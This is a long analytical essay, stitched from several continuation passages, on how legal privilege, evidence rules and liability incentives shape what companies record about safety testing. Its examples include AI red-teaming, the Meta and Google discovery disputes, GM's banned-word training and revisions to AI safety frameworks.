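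Running separate legal and business investigations costs more than running one, and it can keep useful information from the people who need it. Debevoise advises companies to leave recommendations for repairs out of the lawyers' investigation and warns that circulating the report widely weakens the claim of privilege, because judges treat both as signs of a business purpose. If a company follows this advice strictly, its lawyers get a frank account of what went wrong, but the engineers who have to prevent a repeat depend on the business team to find and record the same things. Researchers have since studied this problem by interviewing lawyers who handle breaches.

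### Testing AI models through lawyers

Some lawyers recommend the same two-track method for red-teaming, in which testers try to make an AI model misbehave. Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke wrote *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems* while President Biden's 2023 order on AI was still in force. They point out that proper red-teaming leaves a long paper trail, which companies may be reluctant to create. They advise companies to have outside lawyers hire the testers, to state in the contract that the work will support legal advice, and to use a different team for ordinary business tests.

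They noted that "no court has directly ruled on privilege in this context," but thought courts would probably protect tests that lawyers directed in order to advise on compliance. The argument for privilege is strongest when the question is itself legal, such as whether a hiring tool discriminates, and weaker for tests of general performance, such as the monitor test.

The advice also makes companies less open. A company that shares privileged results with the public or a regulator may lose protection for related documents too, and a court is more likely to remove that protection if the company has published the good results and withheld the rest. Eichen and colleagues say it is safest to disclose nothing based on the testing, or as little as possible and only in general terms. But people who rely on a model card need specific results, and SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries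 of their assessments of catastrophic risk. If the company in the monitor case advertised its 80% catch rate, it would have a hard time keeping the 12 misses from a court, even if lawyers had commissioned the test.

In October 2025, a federal court in New York came close to giving the missing ruling. Authors and news publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and OpenAI claimed privilege over a spreadsheet of prompts and the answers they produced. According to Favro's *Lessons from the OpenAI Litigation on Safeguarding Privileged Information*, the company argued that employees and lawyers had written the prompts after in-house counsel told them to work together on copyright compliance. That sounds much like red-teaming through lawyers. The judge considered the spreadsheet an ordinary business document. Nobody had marked it as privileged or confidential, it contained no comments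 from in-house lawyers, and two entries suggesting that someone contact counsel weren't enough. A file full of lawyers' analysis might have done better, so the ruling leaves open whether privilege can protect red-teaming done through lawyers.

OpenAI also lost most of its privilege claims over technical messages, including Slack discussions of model safety and training. In some of these, employees talked about ignoring legal advice without saying what it was. OpenAI had set up one Slack channel on its general counsel's instructions so that staff could seek legal advice, but the court still reviewed the disputed messages one by one and protected only those that asked for legal advice or contained it.

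Favro stresses that privilege can still cover technical risks under the court's ruling, since OpenAI could withhold passages that recorded its lawyers' concerns about model safety. OpenAI lost privilege mostly over passages in which employees were talking to one another.

A company that uses its own tests as evidence in court may also have to disclose tests it would rather keep private. *Your AI Prompts Aren't 'Thinking.'* (Cox and Dabdoub, 2026) describes a December 2025 ruling in a suit by music publishers against Anthropic. The publishers' side had investigated Anthropic's model Claude using prompts that reflected their lawyers' strategy and would normally count as work product. But because they planned to have witnesses testify about the investigation, the judge ordered them to hand over all the prompts and outputs that their investigators and witnesses had used, including the failed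 attempts. An AI company whose witness praises its red-teaming should expect a similar order. The paper also reports *United States v. Heppner* (2026), in which a judge denied privilege and work-product protection to documents that a fraud defendant had prepared with Claude and then sent to his lawyers.

### Honest reviews and later repairs

Courts could have protected honest self-examination directly, whether or not a lawyer took part. A federal judge in Washington, D.C., tried this in *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), a malpractice suit over a patient's death. The plaintiff wanted the minutes of staff meetings where doctors had reviewed the treatment. The judge refused, reasoning that doctors would not criticise one another's work constructively if their comments could be used in a malpractice suit, and that future patients would suffer. Lawyers call this protection the self-critical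 analysis privilege.

Companies later claimed the privilege for their own internal reviews, and most courts turned them down. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), a crew member hurt on a cruise ship asked for the minutes of its safety committee. The federal appeals court for the western states ruled that no such privilege covered routine safety reviews. It reasoned that companies already have strong reasons to do these reviews, chiefly to avoid accidents and lawsuits, and rarely expect the results to stay confidential. Judges are also reluctant to create new privileges, because each one hides relevant evidence. In 1990 the Supreme Court refused to create one for universities' confidential tenure reviews, partly because it doubted that reviewers would stop being honest without it.

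The judges in *Bredice* and *Dowling* made opposite guesses about how people behave, and neither court had measured that behavior. *Dowling* is persuasive about whether a company will hold a safety meeting, but less persuasive about what people will say when they know someone is taking minutes. Legislatures have since passed statutes protecting some reviews, including those by hospital committees. AI companies have no general protection of this kind for candid accounts of what went wrong.

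Federal Rule of Evidence 407 gives companies some protection after an accident. Plaintiffs cannot use a later repair to prove negligence, a defect, or the need for a warning, but they may use it for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible if the defendant disputes this. The rule is meant to keep defendants from delaying repairs for fear of seeming to admit fault.

Federal Rule of Evidence 407, which limits the use of later safety measures as evidence of fault, covers only measures that would have made the earlier harm less likely. Many courts have held that an investigation is not such a measure, because finding a fault doesn't fix it. In *Rocky Mountain Helicopters v. Bell Helicopters Textron* (1986), a federal appeals court declined to extend the rule to tests that the manufacturer had run after a crash. Some courts have been more protective, so a company can't be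 sure in advance whether the rule will cover its investigation.

Suppose the company adds a second monitor after the customer's records vanish, and an engineer writes a memo explaining why the first one missed multi-step actions. The rule protects the second monitor but probably not the memo. A company that cared only about its legal risk would add the monitor and write little about why the first one failed, and the next team to build a monitor might repeat the mistake.

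The rule covers only repairs made after the plaintiff's own injury. If the company fixes the agent for new customers in March, and a customer on the old version loses data in April, the rule does not stop that customer from using the March repair as evidence.

### D.C. v. Meta

The District of Columbia sued Meta in October 2023 over harm to teenagers' mental health. In 2025 the District's lawyers noticed that four of the documents Meta had handed over seemed to contain legal advice. They told Meta, which demanded them back, and the District asked Judge Yvonne Williams to rule that the documents weren't privileged.

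The documents date from November 2022 to July 2023, when Meta was already facing a large group of similar lawsuits in federal court in California. In all four, Meta researchers told one another what the company's lawyers had said. According to the D.C. Superior Court, two relayed advice to remove parts of a study that showed Meta knew about teenagers' developmental vulnerability, because government investigators could use them. Another described lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health. The last was about a presentation to executives on teenagers' exposure to harmful content. Williams noted that the lawyers had explicitly advised researchers to "remove", "block" and "limit" their research.

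The District argued that Meta had given up its privilege when a senior executive publicly denied that the company buried research with unwelcome implications. Williams disagreed because the executive had revealed no legal advice. So a company can publicly deny that it suppresses research and still keep secret what its lawyers told the researchers.

The District won on the crime-fraud exception, which removes privilege from legal advice used to further a crime or fraud. In D.C., the exception also covers other misconduct "fundamentally inconsistent with the basic premises of the adversary system". Williams found probable cause to believe that Meta had sought and followed advice to obscure its potential liability in the California litigation, and gave the company seven days to hand over the documents.

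Probable cause means only that a reasonable person would have grounds for the belief. In a footnote, Williams said she was not deciding whether Meta had acted on the advice. Meta called the exchanges "routine, appropriate lawyer-client discussions" and said no research findings had been deleted or destroyed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* (2025).

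Williams refused to reconsider in January 2026, saying Meta could not use "sleight of hand" to recharacterise the documents (Curley, 2026, *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs*). A week after her decision, a federal judge overseeing discovery in California reached the opposite result on the same four documents.

#### The federal ruling

In the ruling quoted in *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged* (Berman, 2026), the federal court agreed that privilege could be lost if a lawyer advised a client to destroy or irreversibly alter evidence, but it found no destruction. Two of the documents concerned possible changes to the proposal for a project called the MYST study, and a researcher had said that the wording ultimately stayed the same. In another, lawyers had discussed redesigning the study, but the disputed messages contained nothing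 about altering evidence. Lawyers' edits did change the presentation slides.

Meta said it had kept the earlier versions of the study documents and slides. The court ordered Meta to hand them over but let it keep its lawyers' advice secret, so the plaintiffs could see what had changed but not why. If the earlier versions turned out not to exist, the plaintiffs could try again.

The two courts applied different law, and the federal judge considered sworn statements from Meta employees that Williams had declined to consider. Williams thought that shaping research to weaken a pending case could itself be misconduct, while the federal court was mainly concerned with whether the plaintiffs could still get the original evidence. The federal court's approach works well if a lawyer softens a slide, because someone can compare the two versions, but it works badly if a lawyer stops a study before it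 starts, because the only record may be a proposal, if anyone wrote one.

#### The appeal

Meta asked the D.C. Court of Appeals to overturn Williams's order, with support from business groups. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), filed jointly with the trade association NetChoice, argued that lawyers routinely advise companies on how to reduce legal risk, and that much of this advice makes a plaintiff's case harder to prove. It said that if such advice counted as obscuring liability, the exception would leave little of the privilege. A second brief, described in LCJ's *In re Meta Platforms, Inc and Instagram, LLC v. District of Columbia*, objected that Williams had not identified a crime or fraud that the lawyers had been hired to further.

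The U.S. Chamber of Commerce has a good point about ordinary editing. In one example from its brief, a lawyer stops a single employee's speculation from appearing as the company's conclusion, which makes the record more accurate, as cutting the engineer's "useless" would. But the brief also cites, as routine, a legal handbook's advice that lawyers instruct managers and employees to stop writing memos about a dispute. That may be lawful and prudent, but it also leaves a less complete record. The Chamber warned that companies unsure of their privilege might avoid lawyers and censor themselves, but under the handbook's advice, lawyers recommend self-censorship too.

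The brief also quoted a Los Angeles state court that had ruled on the same documents three days after the federal judge. That court held that a lawyer's advice on the direction of future research, how to describe it and whether to publish the findings is privileged, as long as nobody destroys the evidence or conceals it in litigation.

In July 2026 the D.C. Court of Appeals refused to intervene. It said it could do so only if the record "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" the conclusion that Meta had used legal advice to further a fraud, according to MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026). The refusal left Williams's order in place, but because the standard is so demanding, it did not endorse her reasoning. In August a federal judge approved a settlement of about $17 billion that covered the District's claims, according to Mealey's *Judge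 Approves $17B Settlement In Meta Social Media Addiction MDL* (2026). The District's case therefore ended without a trial on whether Meta had followed the advice.

### Candour with lawyers and among engineers

Days before that settlement, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge presiding over the states' trial in California, took a narrower view of privilege. Jason Sattizahn, a former Meta researcher, was due to testify that in-house lawyers had pushed him to change his findings. According to the Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026), she refused to bar his testimony outright, though she questioned whether his work on virtual reality was relevant. She considered a lawyer's comments on ongoing research to be business advice, which privilege does not cover, but she protected one document that was entirely a lawyer's legal opinion.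 She also said that even if a lawyer's instruction is privileged, a witness may be able to describe what the report contained before the change.

Meta's wider privilege claims were also in dispute. In March 2026 plaintiffs complained that Meta had been late to hand over more than 73,841 documents it had first listed as privileged, Atkins (2026) reported in *Meta To Face Sanctions Bid Over Addiction MDL Privilege Log*. A judge later ordered Meta to recheck 300 more claims, after plaintiffs alleged a "culture of privilege abuse" and pointed to Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv", short for attorney-client privilege, according to Law360's *Meta Flaunts 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told*. These are one side's accusations, and any company that reviews documents on this scale will make mistakes. But if staff think a label makes a message secret, they may write more freely than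 the law protects, and find out years later that the message was never privileged.

Privilege mainly protects frank discussion with lawyers. A manager can tell the company's lawyer that the monitor looks unsafe and ask what might happen if the agent launches anyway. But the engineer who found the monitor's 12 misses has to tell the people who build the agent and, after the rulings on OpenAI's Slack messages, should assume that a court may read most of that conversation. A company can send more of the discussion through lawyers, but then fewer engineers will see it, and people whose job is to limit liability will influence what gets written down.

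Frank legal advice may still reduce risk, because a manager who hears how a jury would react to the 12 misses might postpone the launch. Outsiders usually cannot check this, because the advice is secret whether the lawyer said to fix the monitor or to stop testing it.

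## How fear of lawsuits changes what people write down

A company doesn't need privilege to protect a finding that nobody wrote down. Staff who worry about a lawsuit can soften their wording, leave out recommendations, skip the written report, or use messages that are soon deleted automatically. In the monitor case, the engineer might call the 12 misses a "coverage issue", drop a proposal for a second monitor, report the test by phone, or post the result in a chat that is deleted overnight.

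The best evidence for these habits comes from a carmaker, hacked companies, and Google's antitrust cases. In all three, people said openly that they were thinking about litigation. The effect of their caution on safety is much harder to determine.

### Softer words

In February 2014, General Motors began recalling cars whose ignition switches could slip out of the "run" position, which cut the power and sometimes stopped the airbags from deploying. The recall grew to about 2.2 million vehicles in the United States. In a *Consent Order* (2014) with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the company admitted that it had failed to report the defect within the five working days the law allows, and it paid the maximum penalty of $35 million.

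The regulator attached GM training slides from January 2008 for engineers who worked on car interiors. One slide listed 68 "judgment words" to avoid in reports and presentations. Some, such as "Hindenburg", "Kevorkianesque" and "rolling sarcophagus", aren't needed to explain a fault, but the list also included "safety", "serious", "dangerous", "failure", "problem" and "defect". GM suggested "Issue, Condition, Matter" in place of "problem", and "Does not perform to design" in place of "defect".

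GM said it discouraged such words because they were vague, CNN (2014) reported. *GM recall investigation reveals banned words* (Associated Press) reports that the training also gave a legal reason, which was that "defect" could be regarded as a legal admission. The slides told engineers to imagine their words in a major newspaper, and reproduced memos from disputes over Ford and DaimlerChrysler vehicles. In one memo, a Ford engineer recommended a campaign to fix certain vehicles made between 1996 and 2000. GM put this under the heading "State only the Facts", apparently as a warning, although an engineer who thinks a car needs fixing ought to say so.

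GM had reason to discourage vague safety comments, but none of its three model comments gave any idea of how much harm the fault could do. In its slides, GM recommended "Broke & separated 10mm" over "failed", and a mechanic would also prefer the first. It recommended replacing "This is a lawsuit waiting to happen" with an exact account of windscreen wipers that ran for a few seconds and then quit for several minutes. GM had reviewed ten weeks of safety comments from employees driving company cars and judged that 34% contained inappropriate language. But one of its examples of an unhelpful comment read "Dangerous ... almost caused accident". That comment needs more detail, but an investigator could use it to decide which complaint to open first.

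#### GM's rules and the 12 misses

Careful wording can make a record more accurate, and editing the engineer's message about the monitor is a fair test of when it does. An editor following GM's rules would remove "useless" because it is a judgement and "dangerous" because it is on the list. The editor would also treat the warning that the real miss rate could be worse as speculation and remove it. The edited message might read: "The monitor did not flag 12 of 60 staged actions, mostly multi-step ones. We wrote all 60 tests."

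This version is better than the cautious lawyer's edit about "opportunities to improve the monitor's coverage", which GM's rule against vagueness would forbid, and it corrects the engineer's exaggeration. But a manager reading it wouldn't learn that the missed actions could do damage, or why it matters who wrote the tests.

Editors improve a record when they cut exaggeration, but they damage it if they also cut accurate statements of severity or doubt. A list of banned words does both, because it forbids "dangerous" whether or not the thing described is dangerous.

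NHTSA (2014) said that GM's training had discouraged words that engineers need, and that the company had to rethink its philosophy. GM agreed to encourage discussion of defects and their consequences, and to train staff to disavow statements like those in the training slides. That commitment outlasts the rest of the order, most of which ran for three years.

Neither the order nor the slides prove that the word list delayed the recall. GM had other problems, and for years its engineers had treated the switch as a customer convenience issue. But Anton Valukas, the lawyer GM hired to investigate, found that a number of employees took no notes at critical safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers didn't want any. Such a belief can spread without written instructions, and it leaves investigators with less evidence.

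### Missing recommendations and missing reports

Companies that have been hacked face a more pressing version of GM's choice, because they usually expect customers to sue. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) examines what lawyers do in the weeks after a breach, using 69 interviews held between 2020 and 2022.

*Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023), a companion paper based on the same number of interviews, lists the interviewees as 28 lawyers, 20 technical investigators, 16 people from the insurance industry and 5 others, including regulators. The researchers identified which firms insurers had approved to handle breaches, and interviewed people from 70% of the law firms and 65% of the investigation firms that had ties to more than two insurers. At least two researchers joined each call in the lawyer study. The researchers sent interviewees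 a summary of the findings and made only minor changes in response to their feedback. The two papers differ on whether the researchers recorded any of the calls.

A company with cyber insurance typically calls a hotline after a breach. A law firm usually answers, recommends an investigator, and directs the investigation. One law firm was on the approved lists of about 80% of the insurers that Woods and colleagues identified, so the habits of a few lawyers can shape how hundreds of companies record their breaches. Investigation firms circulated spreadsheets showing how particular lawyers liked findings to be presented.

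#### What lawyers kept out

Schwarcz and colleagues found that none of the 23 lawyers they asked about documentation always encouraged a final written report on a cybersecurity investigation. About half usually told investigators not to write one. One lawyer estimated that three-quarters of investigations produced a report before 2020, when a court ordered Capital One to hand over its own, and that at most a quarter did afterwards. An investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in under 5% of cases, since it would have to "document all the screw ups".

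Some lawyers allowed a report but kept recommendations out of it. One gave the example of an investigator who proposes nine improvements, of which the client makes three. If one of the other six would have stopped a later breach, the next plaintiff could use the written list to argue that the company had ignored its own expert. Lawyers also worried that general security advice would weaken the claim of privilege.

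Lawyers edited the wording too. One asked for "no adjectives, no adverbs". A former investigator described two or three days of argument over whether a report could call a server vulnerable, even though that is a technical finding. Another had learned never to comment in writing on a client's security, even if the client's password was "passw0rd".

Several lawyers said they were less likely to ask for a report if the client's security had been very poor or a lawsuit looked likely, and more likely to if the client had taken good precautions. This selection may do more harm than the editing, because even if every report were accurate, someone who studied them all would still conclude that breaches mostly happen to careful companies.

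#### Who was refused the findings

Insurers almost never received anything in writing. They usually got a phone call, and some lawyers showed them slides but wouldn't let them keep copies or take photographs. This left insurers with little evidence about which security measures work. One underwriter said that after heavy ransomware losses in 2020, their company had overhauled its model from personal understanding "and not from real data".

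Lawyers also kept findings from some of the client's own staff. Many limited the important discussions to a small group of decision-makers. Technical employees might join a call to supply information and then have to leave. Auditors and business partners also had trouble getting documents.

Regulators got more information when they had power over the company. A state insurance regulator could usually get it because it could threaten to revoke an insurer's licence. Many lawyers saw no point in cooperating with the Federal Trade Commission, because they thought it was either too understaffed to act or likely to punish a company however much it cooperated. Another regulator told the researchers that it had more or less stopped asking for reports because usually nobody had written one.

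#### What this did to learning

Investigators said the missing reports made networks harder to fix. It is impractical to read out 7,000 internet addresses over the phone for a client to block, and the employee who hears a long-term recommendation may have left before anyone acts on it. The head of IT also has no report to show the executives who control the budget. Investigators said lawyers often garbled technical advice when they passed it on.

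Woods and colleagues found that most lawyers did not think companies were less likely to act on spoken recommendations than on written ones, though a sizeable minority did. Some of the lawyers' objections to written recommendations are fair. Investigators sometimes paste in standard advice to sell more of their services, and early theories about a breach are often wrong. In one case, a chief executive believed the attackers had got in through the IT director's computer, until timestamps showed the breach had begun earlier. Keeping that theory out of the final report made sense, but a dated note that someone had proposed it and a colleague had disproved it would have saved a later investigator from pursuing it again.

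### How much the interviews can prove

Interviews can show how people respond to legal risk, but not how common each response is or what results from it, as Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge. They did not compare later breaches at companies with and without written reports, so the study can't show how many attacks the missing reports allowed. They also didn't track how many people turned down an interview, and those who accepted had reasons to defend their professions. Investigators, for example, earn money from writing reports.

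Woods and colleagues also thought the net effect of putting lawyers in charge was hard to judge. Lawyers help companies meet notification rules and manage a crisis, and the insurance hotlines give small firms a plan they might otherwise lack.

The evidence that legal exposure causes the silence is stronger than the evidence that the silence causes breaches. Several lawyers said they had changed their practice because of the Capital One ruling. They commissioned fewer reports for the clients with most to hide, though some still commissioned one when a client's regulators would expect it. Woods told The Stack, a technology news site, that the extreme approach was much less common in the UK, where lawsuits over breaches matter less.

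The findings were different for work done before a breach, such as risk assessments and tests in which hired experts try to break in. Privilege rarely covers this work, yet most interviewees thought the benefits of prevention far outweighed the risk that a plaintiff would later use the documents. One lawyer reasoned that an assessment was very unlikely to identify the exact weakness that attackers later used. A few others worried that some clients would hold back.

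AI safety testing is more like this work than like a breach investigation, because most of it happens before anything has gone wrong. The interviews therefore give only weak support to the fear that AI companies will stop testing their models, and better support to the fear that their written reports will become less candid. Some lawyers toned down assessments that used red labels or dramatic warnings. One told the testers to leave a terrible assessment "in draft form", and another said that particularly negative reports never reached the client, which can't fix weaknesses it doesn't know about.

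### Messages that delete themselves

In 2008, according to the Justice Department's *Plaintiffs' Closing Statement* in its antitrust case over online search, Google's top lawyer, Kent Walker, reminded staff that the company was facing several significant legal and regulatory matters. He warned that "anything you write can become subject to review in legal discovery" and that others might take it out of context. Google then dealt with the problem partly by making many of its internal chats disappear by default.

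The Justice Department described the settings in a 2023 request for sanctions. The software permanently deleted a chat after 24 hours with "history off" and generally kept it for 30 days to 18 months with "history on". All one-to-one chats started with history off, so an employee who wanted to keep one had to change the setting.

Google also ran training called "Communicate with Care", which told staff to add a lawyer to emails on sensitive subjects, according to the ABA Journal's *Federal judge who ruled against Google is 'taken aback' by its efforts*. Adding a lawyer makes an email look like a request for legal advice. Other Google training told employees to avoid terms such as "market share" and "dominance". The company used these practices together with deletion.

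#### What the judges did

Three federal judges considered these practices, and their responses differed.

In March 2023, Judge James Donato in San Francisco ruled that Google had fallen "strikingly short" of its duty to preserve evidence in lawsuits over its app store brought by Epic Games, state attorneys general and others (Courthouse News quotes the ruling at length). He said Google had been free to choose any deletion period for its internal chats, but was wrong to let individual employees decide what to keep after the lawsuits began. He also found that Google had intended to keep the lost messages out of the litigation, according to Fox Business' *Judge accuses Google of falling 'strikingly short' in retaining employee chat messages*. He ordered Google to pay the plaintiffs' legal fees for the dispute over the chats, Legal Dive reported, and put off deciding whether to go further. That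 December, he told jurors in Epic's trial that they could assume the missing chats would have hurt Google, and they found for Epic.

Judge Amit Mehta, who heard the search case in Washington, D.C., criticized Google more harshly but imposed no sanctions, because they would not have changed his view of its liability. In August 2024 he ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, and said he was "taken aback" by how far the company went to keep its discussions off the record. Judge Leonie Brinkema reached a similar result in Virginia in 2025, in a case about online advertising. Edelman, in *Google Android Tying Confirmed Unlawful*, quotes her warning that Google's misuse of privilege "may well be sanctionable", and notes that the courts that declined to presume the missing messages would have hurt Google had already found against it.

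Judges Mehta and Brinkema had enough evidence to rule against Google without the deleted chats. Deletion helps a company most when the surviving evidence is thin, and the judge may then have little reason to suspect that anything important is missing. Google lost all three cases, but nobody knows how many claims lawyers never brought because the messages had been deleted.

Under Donato's distinction, if the company in the monitor case used Google's settings and had no reason to expect a lawsuit, the engineer's message would lawfully disappear the next day, eight months before the agent wiped the customer's records. The log of the 60 trials might survive, but the customer would have a harder time proving that anyone had told the managers what it meant.

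Short-lived messages can also make people more frank with one another. An engineer might call the monitor "useless" in a disappearing chat but say nothing in a permanent one. The comment would help colleagues who read it that day, but not the person who takes over the monitor a year later or an outside investigator.

### AI safety frameworks

No comparable study covers what engineers at AI companies leave out of their notes, and the advice that Meta's lawyers gave its researchers is one of the few known examples of such pressure at any large technology company. Safety frameworks are easier to examine because companies publish each version. If lawyers were weakening their promises, firm commitments should gain conditions over time, and some have.

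| Version | What the company promised | Reason or condition it gave |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | To pause training of more powerful models if it could not meet its own safety standards | It wanted safeguards to keep pace with capabilities |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | To release only models whose risk it rated "medium" or lower after safeguards, and to stop developing any it still rated "critical" | It wanted fixed limits on the risk it would accept |
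| Anthropic, October 2024 | To apply its required safeguards, unless a competitor reached the same danger threshold without equivalent ones | It said it would then press the US government to regulate |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | To apply its safeguards, but possibly adjust them if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protection | It would announce the change and first check that overall risk would not rise meaningfully |
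| Anthropic, February 2026 | To delay development in some circumstances, depending partly on whether it was ahead of its competitors | It said one company could not solve the problem by stopping alone |

The 2023 promises weren't absolute either. Anthropic's first policy, for example, let the company loosen its rules in an extreme emergency. But the later exceptions apply when a competitor is less careful, which is much more likely to happen.

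In explaining its 2026 change, Anthropic said that tests often left it unclear whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that a single company might be unable to meet the strictest security requirements by itself. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. The new policy separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

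None of these reasons mentions lawsuits, and the dates only partly support a legal explanation. Anthropic added its exception for competitors in October 2024, and OpenAI added a similar one six months later. California's SB 53, which penalises large developers for breaking their own frameworks, became law in September 2025, too late to explain either exception. But state consumer protection laws already applied to misleading promises when both companies made these changes.

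Anthropic's 2026 revision came less than two months after SB 53 took effect, so the timing is more suggestive. Anthropic had published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to satisfy the law, and described its older policy as voluntary. OpenAI did much the same in May 2026 with its Frontier Governance Framework. A lawyer might recommend separating the promises that the state can enforce from the more ambitious ones. But a company may also keep separate documents because the law has its own definitions and it doesn't want to rebuild its whole policy around them.

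The 2026 policy also committed Anthropic to publishing regular risk reports, which give plaintiffs more to quote. A company mainly trying to limit its legal exposure would probably not have added them. On the public evidence, competition explains the new conditions better than fear of lawsuits does, and no public document ties any of the changes to legal advice. Drafts with lawyers' comments might show whether legal advice played a part, but those are probably privileged. Future versions may be more legally cautious, now that the Midas Project has used OpenAI's own framework against it.

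Adding a condition can also make a framework more honest. If Anthropic would never have stopped training while its competitors carried on, the 2023 wording overstated its commitment, much as "strong protection" overstated what the monitor could do, and the 2026 wording corrected it. But the new promise is harder to check, because an outsider who knows that the safeguards were missing must now establish whether Anthropic was ahead of its competitors at the time, as well as whether training continued.

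## How liability can discourage safety research

The engineer who found the monitor's 12 misses could have left them out of every report and still fixed the monitor. But if the company had never run the 60 trials, nobody would have known the monitor needed fixing. Economists have worked out when the law gives a company a reason to look for dangers in its product, and when not looking costs the company less.

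### What a test costs the company

*Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992) sets out the basic argument. A company must decide whether to pay to learn about a risk before it decides how much to spend on precautions. If it has to pay for all the harm it causes, it makes the choice that is best for society as a whole, because it bears the full cost of guessing wrong. If it pays only when it has been careless, the result depends on whether courts judge the company by what it knew or by what it should have found out.

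In a hypothetical example, an AI model has a 10% chance of a hidden flaw that would cause $100 million of harm. A $2 million test would always find the flaw, and a $20 million repair would remove it. Without a test, the expected harm is $10 million, so repairing the model would cost more than the harm it would be expected to prevent. With a test, the company spends $2 million and has a 10% chance of spending another $20 million on the repair, for an expected cost of $4 million. Testing therefore saves $6 million on average.

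A company that always pays for the harm will test, since 4 is less than 10. Lawyers call this rule strict liability.

Now suppose the company pays only for flaws it knew about. If it doesn't test, it owes nothing, and the expected harm of 10 falls on other people. If it tests, it expects to spend 4, so it doesn't test. It wouldn't test even if the test were free, because it would still expect to spend 2 on repairs that nobody could blame it for skipping if it hadn't tested. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, call liability limited to known flaws the "actual information" rule. They show that a company is better off uninformed whenever informed companies would have to spend more on precautions, on average, than a court would expect of an uninformed one.

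Under a third rule, the company also pays if it should have tested and did not. American negligence law already works this way in principle, but the victim has to prove the failure to test was negligent. If the chance of proving it is *q*, the company expects to pay 10*q* for skipping the test, so it tests only when *q* is above 0.4.

Finally, most repairs are imperfect. Suppose the company always pays for harm, the repair cuts the harm from 100 to 10, and a written record of the flaw multiplies the damages for that remaining harm by *k*, because jurors punish a company that knew. Testing now costs 2, plus a 10% chance of paying 20 for the repair and 10*k* in damages, for an expected total of 4 + *k*. Not testing has an expected cost of 10, so the company stops testing when *k* exceeds 6.

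| Rule | Expected cost if it tests | Expected cost if it doesn't | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays for all harm | 4 | 10 | Tests |
| Pays only for flaws it knew of | 4 | 0 | Doesn't test |
| Also pays for failing to test, proved with probability *q* | 4 | 10*q* | Tests if *q* is above 0.4 |
| Pays for all harm; repair leaves harm of 10 and a record multiplies those damages by *k* | 4 + *k* | 10 | Tests if *k* is below 6 |

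A *k* of 6 means punitive damages of five times the compensation. The US Supreme Court has said that few awards above nine times compensation will be constitutional, so this ratio is within the legal range, but punitive awards are rare and most are much smaller. The fourth rule is therefore a serious problem mainly for companies that expect an angry jury. It is also perverse, because it multiplies the damages of a company that found the flaw and removed 90% of the harm.

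### Why a missing record has to cost something

In the fourth case, the multiplier discourages testing because it applies only to a company that tested. If a court treated a missing test as severely as an unflattering one, a company that didn't test would expect to pay 10*k* and one that did would expect to pay 4 + *k*. The company would then test at any *k* of 1 or more. Lowering *k* for honest records would also work, and several of the legal protections that companies ask for amount to that.

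The company could also test and write nothing down. It would find the flaw, repair it, and escape the multiplier, at an expected cost of 5. Nobody in the example is worse off, but it assumes that the people who make the repair understand the finding perfectly. Unwritten findings are hard to pass on accurately, as they were for the investigators who had to read out thousands of internet addresses over the phone. The next team to build a monitor would also have no record to work from.

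American law does little about either gap, since Rule 37(e) covers only records that once existed. The customer can still argue that a reasonable company would have run a test, but then has to show which test and that it would have found the flaw, which brings *q* below 0.4.

#### Insurance and reputation

Insurance can weaken the incentive to test even when the company is always liable. If an insurer charges a premium of 10 whether or not the company tests, testing adds 4 to the company's costs and saves it nothing. Bajtelsmit and Thistle found another problem that remains when premiums do reflect precautions. A company that tests will face a bill of either 2 or 22, while one that doesn't can pay a fixed 10. A company that dislikes uncertainty enough will choose the fixed bill, although in this example it would pay 6 more on average.

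They also describe an insurance policy that solves this. Every customer pays a little more, and the insurer refunds the extra cost of precautions to those who discover a danger and deal with it. The insurer can do that only if it learns what the tests found, but the lawyers who handle data breaches rarely gave insurers anything in writing.

Concern for reputation, by contrast, encourages testing. If an accident would cost the company more than 40 in lost business, a 10% chance of one outweighs the 4 it would spend on testing and repair, so the company tests even if it is never liable. AI companies also test because a model that misbehaves is harder to sell. The example shows whether each rule encourages or discourages testing, but a real company's choice also depends on how much business it stands to lose, which nobody outside the company knows.

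### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) comes close to the rule that the company always pays. It covers products, including software, placed on the market after 8 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. They do not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless or knew of the defect.

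Ignorance is therefore a poor defence. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The defence depends on what could have been found, not on what the company looked for, so a developer that skipped a test its rivals ran routinely would have trouble using it.

The directive also lets a court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it has, once the claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible. Disclosure is limited to what is necessary and proportionate. Judges must consider trade secrets and can take steps to keep them confidential. If the defendant fails to disclose, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the defendant proves otherwise.

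That presumption works well against a company that hides a test, but less well against one that never ran a test and so has no result to disclose. A second presumption partly fills the gap. If technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that a defect or its link to the damage is likely, the court must presume it. The company may rebut that too, most obviously with its test records, but a developer with no records would have little to rebut it with.

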